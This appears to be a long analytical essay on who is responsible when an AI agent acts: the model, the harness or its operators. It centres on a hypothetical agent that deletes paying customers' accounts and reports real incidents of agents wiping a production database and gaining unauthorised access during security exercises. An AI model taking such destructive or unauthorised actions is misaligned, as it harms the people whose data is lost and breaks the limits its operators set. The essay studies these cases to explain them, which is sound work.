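# Who acts when an AI agent system acts: attributing stated values and violations to models, code and people

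## The parts of an agent system

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out a task, such as repairing a program or tidying a database, by taking actions as well as producing text. The model is a trained set of numerical weights, such as one named version of Claude or GPT, that turns input text into output text. Ordinary code and files around the model let the agent run commands, read the results, and keep notes from one day to the next. Because so many parts contribute to each action, it is often unclear who or what acted when an agent does something that "the model" had ruled out in an earlier answer.

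A hypothetical company keeps its customer records in a database. An employee asks a model in a chat window whether it would ever delete customer records without authorisation, and the model answers that it never would. The company then builds a maintenance agent on the same model, and an employee asks the agent to clean up the test accounts before a migration. Twenty minutes later, 4,100 accounts have been deleted, including 1,900 that belonged to paying customers and that nobody had authorised the agent to delete.

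The company's agent has a planner, which is a series of calls to the model that answered in the chat. A call is one request to a model and the output it returns. The planner divides the task and assigns the parts, a role engineers call the orchestrator. A search subagent, which is a separate series of calls with its own input, looks things up using a cheaper model. A memory file stores notes between sessions. A retry loop calls the planner's model again whenever a command fails. An automatic approval rule lets every database command run without a person's approval.

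The code that joins these parts is the harness. It builds the input for each call, runs the tools and determines when to continue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, writes an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model layer and harness, and adds that when M contains several models, the harness must also select which one acts at each step. In the company's agent, M contains two models. Usage of the term "harness" varies slightly. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and output format and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms.

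### The deletion, call by call

The employee typed one sentence, but the planner's first call includes much more. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) lists what goes into the first input of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The input includes general instructions, a list of tools, and a description of file and network permissions, with directions on when to ask the user before running a command. These are followed by any instructions from the developer and from the user's own files, a note of the current folder and, finally, the user's message. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) works similarly, with a prompt builder that assembles the opening text from modules for persona, memory, tool conventions, environment, behavioural rules and skills.

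The opening text in the company's agent contains a rule against deleting customer records without authorisation. It also contains the memory file, which includes a note from a session three weeks earlier that accounts with no login for 90 days are test accounts and that the database team has approved removing them. The team had approved this for a practice copy of the database, but the call that produced the note left that out.

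The planner's first output is a request to start the search subagent, with a task message to list the test accounts, meaning those with no login for 90 days. The harness then starts a new series of calls to the cheaper model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it works from a message written by the main model and does not see the earlier conversation or the files the main model has read. Two of the built-in subagents also skip the project's instruction files, so they receive a rule from those files only if the task message repeats it.

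The company's subagent queries the database. The results include a subscription status column, which shows that 1,900 of the accounts are paying. But the task was to produce a list, so the subagent's last message gives a count of 4,100 inactive test accounts and the name of a file with their account numbers. The planner receives only this message. According to Anthropic's developer guide, intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent. The harness may also alter the message before it reaches the planner. Claude Code, for example, scans each report and puts a warning line in front of text that imitates the harness's own tags.

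The planner's second call, which now has the summary in its input, produces a tool call. This is still only structured text, which names the database tool and supplies a deletion command. Bolin explains that in Codex, the harness executes the tool call, adds the result to the end of the previous input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message with no tool call. In the company's agent, the harness checks the tool call against the approval rule before passing it to the database. The rule allows any database command, so the harness passes on the deletion command without requesting human approval.

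The database rejects the command because invoices are still attached to the accounts. The retry loop adds the error message and a fixed instruction to correct the command and try again to the input, then calls the model a third time. The new output is a command to delete the invoices first and then the accounts. The rule allows it, and the database carries it out. A fourth call, whose input includes the row counts, produces a closing message telling the employee that the test accounts are gone.

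The note in the memory file came from a model call three weeks before the calls it shaped, and the company's own software stored it and supplied it to them. A model cannot write to a disk. In the scheme that Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes, the model outputs a request to create or edit a file, and the customer's application executes the request on storage that the customer controls. A later conversation can continue from the same notes only if the application provides the same storage. Claude Code loads its memory files at the start of every session, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". The files influence the model's output, while the client software enforces the rules in its settings regardless of that output. In the company's agent, the rule against deleting customer records was context, and the rule that approved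 database commands was configuration.

### The answer in the chat window

When the model answered in the chat, it had almost none of this text. Its input was the chat product's standard instructions and the employee's question.

| Text in the input | Call that answered in the chat | Call that produced the final deletion command |
|---|---|---|
| Question about deleting records | Yes | No |
| Company's rule against unauthorised deletion | No | Yes |
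| Note that the team had approved removal | No | Yes |
| Subagent's summary | No | Yes |
| Description of the database tool | No | Yes |
| Error message with instruction to retry | No | Yes |
| Customers' subscription status | No | No |

The two calls share the weights and very little else. *Phronix* (2026) describes a model as stateless, meaning it samples each answer afresh and keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt. Perrier and Bennett (2025) note in *Position* that a model will therefore have no record of a commitment it made in an earlier exchange unless someone reinserts that exchange. Even within one session, a commitment may survive only in condensed form. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a size limit.

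The last row of the table shows a different problem. The subscription status appeared in the subagent's calls and the company's rule in the planner's, but no single call had both. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) formalizes this pattern. It treats a run as a sequence of states, one per step, and counts an ingredient of the agent's identity, such as a constraint, as active at a step only if it is present in a way that can affect the next output. If ◇p means "p holds at some step in the stretch of time under study", then ◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but the converse fails because p and q may hold only at different steps. Perrier and Bennett worry about an agent that can state its name, role and constraints when asked about each, yet never has all of them in the input when it selects an action. Such an agent can "talk in character while acting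 out of character". The same logic describes the deletion, with the company's rule as p and the subscription status as q.

Researchers call a mismatch between stated values and actions a say-do gap. A stated value is a model's answer when asked what it would or would not do, and a violation is an action by the agent system that conflicts with that answer. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measure this gap in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They ask an agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, present a workplace scenario with several options, and then push back on its choice. A separate model rates the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judges whether the final choice complied with the policy. A run counts as a gap if the commitment scores at least 4 and the final choice breaks the policy.

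All three models that Kang and colleagues tested scored 4 or more in every run. With the standard persona and memory text loaded, between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs, depending on the model, still ended in a violation. Because commitment was at the ceiling throughout, the gap here is the violation rate, and the researchers could not use the opening question to predict which model would comply more often. Unlike in the company's case, the question, scenario and pushback formed a single conversation, so the promise was in the input when the model made its choice. A missing promise therefore cannot explain these violations, though it might explain the company's.

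*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) uses "say-do gap" more narrowly, for a session in which a model refuses or objects in its text while also issuing the harmful tool call. Its tests involve no planner or memory. The company's deletion is a gap only in the broad sense, because no single model call both objected and deleted, and only if "do" refers to the state of the database rather than the agent's account of it. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations makes the same distinction. In its example, an agent may end by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

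### Cause, prediction and responsibility

"Who deleted the records?" can be a question about what caused the deletion (causal attribution), what it shows about future behaviour (predictive attribution), or who is responsible for it (moral attribution). In the company's case, the answer can be different for each.

The natural test for causal attribution is to change one part, hold the others fixed and run the task again several times, because outputs vary from call to call. If the approval rule had required a person's consent, an employee would have seen the command before it ran. If the note had mentioned the practice copy, or the summary had mentioned the paying customers, the planner's model might well have produced a different output. The causes therefore include the model's output, the note, the summary and the approval rule.

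A real deletion in spring 2026 had a similar structure. PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds with one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine, and that Railway's interface accepted the request as it would any other with valid credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that until that week such a request took effect at once and nobody could undo it. Railway recovered the data and ended instant deletion through such requests. The model's output and the instant deletion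 were both causes of the loss, but Railway could remove only the instant deletion.

Predictive attribution leads to a different answer in the company's case. Tomorrow's session will load the same note and apply the same approval rule, so the current agent system is likely to make the same kind of mistake again. The incident shows much less about how the same model would behave in another product. The model's description of itself doesn't help much either. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour on everyday tasks, and the answers matched their observed behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared models' self-reported personality scores with traits drawn from records of agents at work and found an average absolute correlation of only 0.11. Both studies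 concern working style and temperament, so they apply to a promise about customer records only by analogy, but they give little reason to treat the chat answer as a forecast.

Moral attribution means deciding who owes the customers an explanation and a remedy. The candidates include the employee who let every database command through without review and the company that put the agent to work on live records, but not the memory note, although it was a cause. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote of "systemic failures" and argued that the episode was more than a single mistaken command, which spreads the blame well beyond the model. Crane also asked the agent to explain itself.

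Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the company ran further tests and found that the model produced the same deletion command in every harness. The company would then have reason to predict trouble wherever it used the model, but the employee's responsibility for the approval rule would not change.

There are four main positions on who acted. The first is that the model acted, because the same weights produced both the promise and the command. The second is that the whole agent system acted, which is consistent with the view in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) that a practical agent is a model operating inside a harness. The third is that each call is a separate actor, because only text that code has put there passes from one call to the next. The fourth is that the builders and operators acted, and that they used the software, however elaborate, as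 an instrument to delete the records.

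## The view that the model is the actor

People who take the model to be the actor conclude that the model broke the promise, because the same weights produced both the promise in the chat window and the command that deleted 4,100 accounts. They accept that the memory file, the summary and the approval rule help explain the deletion, but they still attribute it to the model, just as a car crash is attributed to the driver even when a dark road and a late shift help explain it.

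Something can break a promise only if it could have kept it. In the company's agent, only the two models meet that condition, because nobody trained any other part to have values. The retry loop would keep retrying in the same way if the failed command were one that restored a backup, and the approval rule lets commands through whether or not they are harmful. A model, by contrast, was trained with the aim of making it act well, and that training produced its answer in the chat window.

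The weights also stay the same when the other parts change. The company could rewrite the planner's instructions, empty the memory file and switch to another vendor's harness within a week, and the model would keep whatever dispositions training gave it. Anthropic's tests give this some support. In a simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Claude Mythos 5. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in each run, so the surroundings were not strictly identical, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless much of the conduct comes from the weights.

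On this view, the harness is to the model what tools and a workplace are to a person. The database tool is an instrument, the memory file a notebook, the search subagent a junior colleague, and the approval rule a manager who signs everything. If a bookkeeper in such an office wires money to the wrong supplier, the office may deserve much of the blame, and a sensible firm would fix the office first, but we would still say that the bookkeeper made the payment, rather than the bookkeeper and the office together.

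### Good values in a bad harness

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. A misconfiguration had left the exercises open to the internet, and the company believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It still faulted the models, because "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

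The reasons for that standard are partly practical. A company that trains a model cannot inspect every harness its customers build. Some customers will grant overly broad permissions or keep outdated notes, and a model that behaves well only when the harness is set up correctly will misbehave wherever a customer makes an ordinary mistake. The standard also fits the way people judge character, since they would not call an employee honest for leaving the cash box alone only while it is locked.

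Still, a standard for how the model ought to behave does not establish that the model is the actor. Engineers expect a seat belt to hold when the brakes fail, without considering it the driver. But a violation in a bad harness is evidence about what the model will do elsewhere, because a value that lapses as soon as a safeguard is missing was never firm.

How strong that evidence is depends on what was wrong with the harness. A permissive harness fails to stop bad actions, as the company's approval rule did. A model with good values should still behave well in one, because the lack of a safeguard is no reason to do harm. A misleading harness puts false or incomplete text into the model's input, as the memory note and the subagent's summary did. Even a model with good values can cause harm in that case, and the harm counts against the model only if there was some sign that something was wrong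 with the text.

### What developers' own rules assume

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the October 2025 edition of its version, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) defined the assistant as the entity that a user or developer interacts with, and then treated "model" and "assistant" as near synonyms. A person using a coding agent interacts with both the harness and the weights, so this definition attributes the work of both to the model. OpenAI also described its highest-ranking rules as fixed for "all model instances", so they apply to the model in every call and every harness.

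OpenAI's revised Model Spec of 29 October 2026 calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. Minimising harm, one of the five values, includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, adds that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. These statements all assume that the model acts and can foresee consequences.

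The revised list of risks makes the same assumption. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes three entries: manipulation by third parties, "failures originating with GPT", and harmful instructions from users or developers. The company's memory note and its subagent's summary would count as failures of a model, since model calls produced both. A retry loop that continues after an error, or an approval rule that lets everything through, doesn't clearly fit any of the three entries.

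Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, as more concerned with character and virtue. In both cases, the developer expects good conduct to come from the model. But OpenAI has not been wholly consistent. In the Spec's October 2025 edition, it also called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" for users and developers, which fits better with the view that the builders and operators acted, and it conceded that model behaviour alone cannot remove every risk.

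### Rules for orchestrators and subagents

OpenAI added the main rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. In its *Model Release Notes*, it compared an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope, which limits the consultant to the actions, subgoals and costs that the client has accepted. The October 2025 edition also requires every scope to include a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

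The same edition lists starting subagents as a high-risk activity, along with hacking, deception and self-modification, and forbids all of these unless the model's instructions explicitly authorise them. A model that does delegate must make sure that its subagents, and any subagents of theirs, keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. The 2026 revision, as Mowshowitz notes, adds that GPT should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

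Under these rules, a model that may not delete customer records may not have a subagent delete them either. The company's planner should also have passed on the limits of the job with the task. If its message to the subagent had included the rule against deleting customer records, the subagent might have mentioned the 1,900 paying customers in its report.

Each message carries a label that determines whose instructions count. OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels: root (fixed rules in the Spec itself), system (rules from OpenAI that can vary by product), developer, user, and guideline (weak defaults). Earlier model outputs, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the revision. The table applies the October 2025 rules to the planner's input in the company's agent.

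| Text in the planner's input | Label the harness would probably give it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Company's rule against unauthorised deletion | Developer message | Developer |
| Employee's request to clean up | User message | User |
| Subagent's summary | Tool result | None by default |
| Database error | Tool result | None by default |
| Fixed instruction to correct the command and retry | User message or tool result | User or none |
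| Memory note about the team's approval | Plain text in a developer message, or a quoted file | Developer or none |

The harness determines how much authority the retry instruction and the memory note have. The note had no authority as the output of an earlier call, but it has the same authority as the company's own rules once the harness pastes it unquoted into a developer message. OpenAI anticipated part of this problem and asks models to make their best guess at where untrusted pasted text begins and ends, and to treat that text as if it were in quotation marks.

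OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority too, if doing so matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding agent should normally follow the instruction file in a project's folder. The model should ask first if following such text could cause serious side effects, as a note permitting a mass deletion surely could.

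A subagent's report normally reaches the planner as a tool result, so the planner's model should treat any instruction in it as information. This rule helps when an attacker has planted an order in the report to delete something. The company's report left out a fact and contained no order, so the rule would not have helped.

OpenAI's general rules imply what a subagent may refuse. The user label covers messages from people and is also a catch-all for other data the model needs. If a harness delivers the planner's task message under that label, the message ranks as a user's request. The subagent's model should then refuse whatever it would refuse from a person, such as a task that breaks a root-level rule or contradicts the developer's instructions. Otherwise it should do the work, because OpenAI tells its models never to refuse unless the chain of command requires it. The planner gains no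 authority from sharing weights with the subagent, and the subagent's model has no general right to decline a task just because its input omits the purpose.

### Where the comparison with a worker strains

The company's search subagent received a request for a list and produced one. Its input did not mention a deletion. Models normally lack this kind of information. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 edition that a model running inside a developer's application cannot tell whether there is an end user other than the developer, or how its output relates to what that user sees or does.

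People also act without knowing how others will use their work. If a clerk prints a mailing list and a colleague later uses it for fraud, the clerk printed the list and the colleague committed the fraud. By the same reasoning, the cheaper model made a list and the planner's model deleted the accounts. So far, the view that the model is the actor accounts for the case well enough.

This view runs into trouble when one model fills both roles. Suppose the company had also used the planner's model for the search. In a sense, "the model" would then have had both the company's rule and the customers' subscription status, but never in the same call. A person who has read two memos can combine their contents later, but a model can't combine inputs from separate calls unless the harness brings the two texts together.

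The comparison with tools also has a weakness, because a model can have less control over its tools than a person has. A carpenter chooses a saw, tests it and puts it down if the blade is loose. A model typically chooses which available tool to call, but someone else decides which tools are available, and OpenAI's interface has a setting that fixes in advance which tool will receive the model's output. Developers may also send the model earlier "assistant" messages that it never produced.

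The model's lack of choice over its harness does not by itself defeat the view, since bus drivers seldom choose their buses and still drive them. But a bus doesn't affect the driver's memory, whereas a harness assembles everything a model call has to work with except the weights. The comparison therefore fits the database and the approval rule, which work like equipment, but it fits the memory file and the message labels poorly. A closer parallel would be a worker who wakes each morning with no memory of the day before and relies on notes that the employer edits overnight.

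### Asking, checking and declining

Even a worker who cannot remember who approved a deletion can be careful and call the database team. A defender of the view can argue that a model can be careful too, since a good agent notices when it has too little information and then asks, checks or declines.

OpenAI's rules require this. In one example from the October 2025 edition, a user asks the assistant to clean up an inbox by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotions. OpenAI approves a response that offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions so that the user can recover them, and it marks a response that goes straight to bulk deletion as a violation. OpenAI also recommends backups and dry runs before irreversible steps.

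The company's planner could have taken similar care with little extra work. Its instructions forbade unauthorised deletion, and its only evidence of authorisation was a second-hand note. One more query would have returned the subscription status. The planner could also have output a question for the employee instead of a tool call at any step, whatever the approval rule allowed. The clearest warning was the database error about invoices, because test accounts do not usually have invoices.

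Real models do not always take such opportunities. In one of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude Opus 4.7 almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack a company that it had identified as real in its own reasoning. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

The revised Spec has a root-level rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. GPT can follow this default without knowing what environment it is in. The same revision moved the broader rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. The company's employee did not do so by asking for a clean-up of test accounts.

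OpenAI warns, however, that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that frequent trivial requests could teach users to approve everything automatically. The argument for caution also hardly applies to the subagent, which had no reason to ask what the list was for. A model that declined every task whose purpose it could not see would be useless for much of what developers build. It is reasonable to expect caution from a call whose input contains a warning or an obvious gap, as the planner's did, but not from one whose input looks complete and harmless.

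### The deletion on this view

If the model is the actor, the planner's model deleted the records. The cheaper model wrote a poor summary, which is a different fault.

The planner's model was careless, but it did not knowingly break its promise, since its input described the accounts as test accounts and mentioned an approval. It produced an irreversible command based on a second-hand note, then produced another after the invoices had given it good reason to stop. A person who did that at work could not use the bad note as a full excuse, though the manager who had agreed to sign everything unread would also have to answer for it.

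The company can test this verdict by giving the planner's model equally weak evidence of approval in several other harnesses and counting how often it checks before deleting. If the model usually deletes without checking, the carelessness belongs to the model, and correcting this one note will only postpone the next deletion. If it usually checks first, the company should look for the cause in its own harness.

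## The view that the whole system is the actor

Suppose the company tests the planner's model in ten other harnesses, each with equally weak evidence of approval, and the model nearly always checks before deleting anything. Suppose the cheaper model, the memory file and the retry loop have also caused no trouble in the company's other products. Every part then has a good record, yet 1,900 paying customers have lost their accounts. The fault lay in how the company combined the parts. This is the main reason for saying that the whole agent system (models, harness, memory, tools and permissions) acted.

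People already talk about organisations as actors. A clerk signs the form for a loan and a committee sets the limits, but when people say "the bank lent the money", they mean the bank itself, not just the clerk. Someone who takes the system to be the actor can accept that both a bookkeeper and the firm made a mistaken payment. It is less obvious that a model joined to some files and a loop is enough like a bank to be described the same way.

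### What a model does on its own

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) notes that people use "large language model" both for a trained network and for products that contain one. The network alone is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) adds that this function "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". Even a plain chatbot needs two loops of code around the network. The inner loop samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies.

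By this reasoning, a chat system, not the weights alone, made the promise in the chat window, and a different system containing the same network deleted the records. A defender of the model can fairly answer that the sampling loop is a few lines of code that every product needs, so almost everything distinctive about the promise came from the weights. That argument applies less well to the company's harness, which supplied a misleading note, instructed the model to retry and waived approval.

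Shanahan's main example is BOT, a fictional question-answering system. When a user asks which country lies south of Rwanda, BOT answers Burundi. Shanahan considers it a category mistake to say that the bare network believes this, because the network only models which words tend to follow which and cannot check them against anything. In Shanahan's view, saying that the whole system believes it is at least the right kind of claim, but it is still false for a system as simple as BOT. More capable systems can take images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot. The 2024 paper argues that "belief" needs fewer caveats as systems gain such abilities, because the word originally applied to creatures that find something out and then adjust what they say and do.

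The company's agent has some of these abilities. It queried a database, received an error and changed its command. It is therefore less strained to say that the agent thought the accounts were test accounts than to say that the weights did. But Shanahan is advising on word use and disclaims any metaphysical thesis, so his argument supports making the system the subject of such sentences but does not prove that a single agent exists.

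The 2022 paper also describes fine-tuning from human feedback as slightly skewing the distribution of words. That is hard to reconcile with the large differences in how Claude models behaved in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise.

SayCan, a robot system that Shanahan discusses, is a clearer case of joint action than the deletion. A language model scores how useful each simple action would be for the user's request, such as finding a sponge to clear up a spill. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action currently is. The system performs the action with the highest combined score, which may not be the one the language model scored highest. In the company's agent, the planner's model produced the whole deletion command and the harness passed it on unchanged. The harness had shaped the input and removed an obstacle, but it did not help choose between commands.

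### Beliefs and desires in files

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They describe a language agent as a model plus files of sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The surrounding program gives the sentences these roles by determining how the model processes them. In their view, the model is like the agent's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but is not itself the thinker.

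Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents running on GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a written backstory, and the program adds the resident's observations to a record called the memory stream. The model scores memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and produces a plan for the day, which the program also stores. One resident, Sam Moore, starts the day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it asking people for votes. GPT-3.5 has no such goal, since it also runs the other residents. If anything in Smallville wants to win the election, it is the combination of the model and the text stored for Sam.

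Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish personal from subpersonal processes. A person's plans are personal and can be explained in ordinary terms, while the neural firing behind them is subpersonal. They place a language agent's stored plans on the personal side and the workings of its neural network on the subpersonal side. On this view, blaming the planner's model for the deletion would be like blaming a driver's cortex for a crash. Their argument requires only that these agents behave as though they have beliefs and desires, and they do not insist that the agents really have them.

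*Context Engineering* (2026) also treats the model as a service that the agent calls for reasoning and text. If a company swaps the model, the agent persists with the same orchestrator, tools, memory and policies. A parallel argument for the model is that its weights stay the same when a company replaces the harness. Both observations are true, so persistence cannot show whether the model or the agent is the actor.

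The argument is more vulnerable where it claims that the architecture enforces the roles of the stored sentences. BabyAGI, an early agent program, keeps its tasks in a queue. Suppose a programmer wraps the queue in code that stores the opposite of every task and restores the original when the agent retrieves it. The agent would behave exactly as before, but the stored "desires" would misdescribe the system. When the agent was about to write a poem, the queue would contain "Do not write a poem".

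Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that each agent's architecture determines the role of its stored text, and that this role need not match the text's plain English meaning. Anyone who knows the code can translate the stored sentences into the agent's actual goals. For the altered BabyAGI, this means negating each sentence, so "Do not write a poem" stands for a plan to write one.

The reply succeeds, and it even supports the view that the whole system is the actor, because the same sentence can represent opposite goals in different systems. But it weakens part of the appeal of language agents, which was that people could learn their goals by reading their files, because people must now read the code as well.

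Translation is simple for BabyAGI because a fixed piece of code reverses its tasks. It is harder for most agents, including the company's, because the harness puts stored sentences into a model's input and their effect depends on what the model produces. The company's rule against unauthorised deletion worked this way. If it was one of the system's desires, no code made it function as one, although the harness did enforce the approval rule.

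The model might also have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is unlikely to matter, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and because it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in memory that people can read. The first reason no longer holds for coding agents such as Codex, whose opening input describes their tools. The second matters only if people do read the memory, and nobody had read the company's memory file, although they could have. The more a model's own dispositions override the stored text, the less of the system's behavior the files explain, and the stronger the case for treating the model as the actor.

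### The Chinese room

The idea that a whole can have a mental property that its central part lacks is older than language models. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand out in response to which others. He knows no Chinese, but his replies become so good that people outside cannot tell them from a native speaker's. Because he would still understand no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

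Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply. It holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

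In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle added that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Daniel Dennett objected that this misunderstands the systems reply, since nobody had claimed that being part of a larger system gives the brain anything special. Dennett is right about the logic. If the man does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that the system doesn't, just as a bank can hold a licence that none of its clerks holds. But the systems reply doesn't show that the system understands, and Searle complained that its supporters simply insist that it does. He also warned that if suitable inputs, outputs and a program are enough for a mind, all sorts of things will turn out to have minds. The company's retry loop would be one of them, since it has suitable inputs, outputs and a program.

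The man in the room supplies only labour, and any knowledge of Chinese lies in the rules, whereas the planner's model supplies most of the skill in the company's agent. A person could therefore accept the systems reply about the room and still consider the model the actor in the deletion. Searle imagined the man memorising the rules. In a rough parallel, the company could train the notes and instructions into the model's weights and discard the files, leaving the harness with little to do except run tools. The model and the system would then be nearly the same thing, so naming either as the actor would give nearly the same answer.

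### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) argues that a mind can include objects outside the body. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They add Twin Otto, whose body is physically identical to Otto's but whose notebook says 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and the difference between the two men's beliefs lies entirely in their notebooks.

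Otto's case is clear because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, automatically endorses what he reads, and consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure that past endorsement is necessary, and they leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into the notebook.

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) apply these tests to agents' memory stores, treating easy access as a matter of speed. A store inside the agent's own process responds in about 100 microseconds and a networked one in about 110 milliseconds, while one step of model reasoning takes about a second. In one experiment, they gave agents a fixed time budget for memory and varied only the store's response time. Agents with the fast store repeated none of 12 actions, while those with a 110-millisecond delay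 had no time for a single lookup and repeated 7.2 of 12 on average. The models and the task were the same, so the change in behavior came from the connection between model and memory.

Speed is not enough, however. In another task, Khan and Lipizzi's agents saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, retrieving at most eight results. Their mistakes came from facts that were in the store but missing from those results. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that automatic endorsement fails in such an agent, and that whether it holds depends on how the loop is built. The loop meets the test when code consults the store before every action and acts on the result.

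The company's memory note meets this standard fairly well. The harness put the text into the planner's first input and kept it there for every later call, and the planner's model relied on it. If any agent system has beliefs, this one believed that the database team had approved the removal, much as Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street. The subscription status meets the standard poorly. The agent could have retrieved it with one query, but no code looked it up before the deletion, so the system did not believe that 1,900 of the accounts were paying.

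A standard objection to all such arguments, from Adams and Aizawa, is that no amount of close connection shows an object to be part of a mind rather than an aid to it. Khan and Lipizzi concede this and claim only that a fast, well-connected store does the same job as the text in a model's context window. That is enough to explain the deletion, because the company needed to know what was in the note to predict what the agent would do, whether the note was part of the agent's mind or an aid to it.

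The notebook argument also makes it hard to say where the system stops. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's beliefs could lie partly in a spouse or a secretary, given enough trust and reliance. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the environment, alongside the model and the system, as a possible unit of analysis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a sensible user of a language model does not automatically endorse its output, so the model remains something the user consults. The company's employee, however, let every command through unread. By Clark and Chalmers' tests, this carelessness brings the employee and the agent closer to forming one system, which makes it harder to decide which of them to blame.

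### Three votes against deletion

The strongest reason to treat a whole as an agent in its own right comes from research on groups of people. Suppose the company replaces the planner's judgment with a vote among three subagents. The agent may delete an account only if the account is inactive, the team has authorised its removal and a backup exists. Each subagent finds a different condition unmet.

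| | Inactive? | Authorised? | Backed up? | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subagent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Subagent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three subagents would keep the account. But if the harness counts votes on each condition and then applies the company's rule, every condition passes by two to one and the harness deletes the account. With ten subagents and ten conditions, each condition could pass by nine votes to one even though all ten subagents opposed the deletion.

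Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives an example with the same pattern, in which three worker-owners consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. In Pettit's terms, the group uses the premise-centred procedure if it votes on the conditions and the conclusion-centred procedure if it votes on the final question. The problem first came up in law, where judges can reach different verdicts on the same case depending on which procedure they use. Pettit calls the general form the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' majority view on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both. Pettit and Christian List proved a general version, which is roughly that no procedure that treats all members and all questions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent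 set of group views.

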